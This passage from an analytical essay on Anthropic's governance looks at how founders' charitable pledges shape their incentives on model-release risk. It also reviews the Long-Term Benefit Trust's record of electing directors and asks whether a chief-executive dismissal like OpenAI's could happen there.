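times what it was before. A founder who values both equally (w = 1) has as much reason to want a high price as ever.

The table applies this to the threshold model's first example, in which a large stake raised a director's limit from 10% to 23%.

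| Value the founder puts on a charity's dollar | Remaining interest in the share price | Releases models with risks below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 13% |
| Half that of a dollar kept | 60% | 19% |
| The same as a dollar kept | 100% | 23% |

Not all of this is selfish bias, because charities can do real good with the money. A sincere donor should count that good as a public benefit and weigh it against the harm a release might cause. At the offer price, the seven founders' pledges are worth about $111 billion, so a 10% rise would bring charities about $11 billion. If a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion, that gain would justify adding at most about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A donor who did this sum honestly would have little reason to accept a large risk. But nobody can measure a new model's risk to within a tenth of a percentage point, and a donor who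 is proud of the good the money will do may be too ready to assume that the risk is small.

A founder's incentives also depend on their plans for giving. A founder who wanted to give away shares soon after the lock-up ended would care about the price at that time. One who planned to give over several decades would have more reason to worry about a disaster that could destroy the company. A founder who wanted to fund work on AI safety would defeat that purpose by taking risks to raise the money.

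A founder can give shares away and still vote them. Dario Amodei can vote 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, presumably because he donated them on that condition. Those shares are about 2% of his disclosed holding, so he seems still to hold most of the 80%, unless he has made other donations that the figure leaves out. Donations would not affect Founder LLC's votes as long as enough founders kept the minimum holding.

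Anthropic itself made a similar commitment, planning to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, subject to shareholders' approval, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. If it did so after the first such rise, the fund would hold 7% of the shares and be worth 2.1 times its starting value. The fund and pledges by founders and employees would together direct about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public causes. Like the warrant held by the OpenAI Foundation, the fund gives directors who own few shares a charitable reason to want the company to grow quickly.

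### The Trust's record

The trustees took a long time to get the power that Anthropic had promised them. In December 2023 they elected one of five directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, gives September 2027 as the deadline for them to elect a majority. They got one well before that, when Narasimhan was appointed on 14 April 2026. But Kingston answered "Kinda" when he asked whether the Trust really elected a majority of the board.

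One reason for doubt is that outsiders have had to work out who chose each director. Anthropic did not mention the trustees when it announced Liddell's appointment, so loops inferred their role by eliminating the other possibilities. The trustees' directors also lost their majority when Kreps resigned in May, which left three of them on a board of six. By early October, about three years after Anthropic announced the Trust, they had outnumbered the other directors for only a few weeks.

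The most disputed safety decision of that period was Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 from its commitment to pause work on dangerous models. The directors chosen by the trustees were not yet a majority, so they could not have blocked the change without another director's vote. The change is therefore weak evidence of what the trustees would do with a full majority. They may have supported it, opposed it or had mixed views.

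Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities, is also a weak test of the board's independence. The company presented the limits as its own choice. If the trustees advised caution, they and the managers wanted the same thing, so the outcome doesn't show who would have won a disagreement. It would be much stronger evidence if the directors the trustees appointed forced a decision on unwilling managers, or if the trustees replaced a director who had ignored a serious risk.

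The trustees have also changed. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's trustees in 2023. The Trust now includes Ben Bernanke, an economist, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. They may be good at choosing directors and at noticing when managers are hiding something. But unless other trustees or independent advisers can judge the technical evidence, thezvi was right that the Trust is not an AI safety body.

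### Could a dismissal end as it did at OpenAI?

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of Altman's dismissal answering worried investors and customers. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he told them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The company had a conventional board with duties to shareholders, and trustees who could influence the board only by choosing its members. A trustee who lost confidence in the chief executive would have to persuade other trustees and then a majority of the directors, several of whom had business careers and reputations to protect.

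Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought stability was a key aim of the design. But when TheWrap asked whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's, she replied, "Yes, I think we could." Directors have duties to shareholders, but they also know who put them on the board and why. If the trustees chose directors mainly for their willingness to resist management, those directors might dismiss the chief executive.

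Israel's answer has become more plausible since the listing. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but if thezvi is right, they could also vote with the founders to overrule the trustees. This should worry supporters of the Trust, because a dismissal would be easier to reverse and the trustees would be less likely to attempt one.

According to UA.News, Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trustees and founders might differ from those of other shareholders. Anthropic's claim that the founders are good stewards of the mission is a reason to insulate the company from investors who care only about profit, but it doesn't explain why founders should have power over the trustees who are meant to check them.

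loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and expected that it might do so as part of the listing. Publication would let outsiders see what limits the trustees face. It would not tell them how the trustees judge the directors' work. An annual account of how long each seat had been empty, and whether the trustees had asked the board to reconsider a safety decision, would help outsiders to judge whether the trustees use the power they have.
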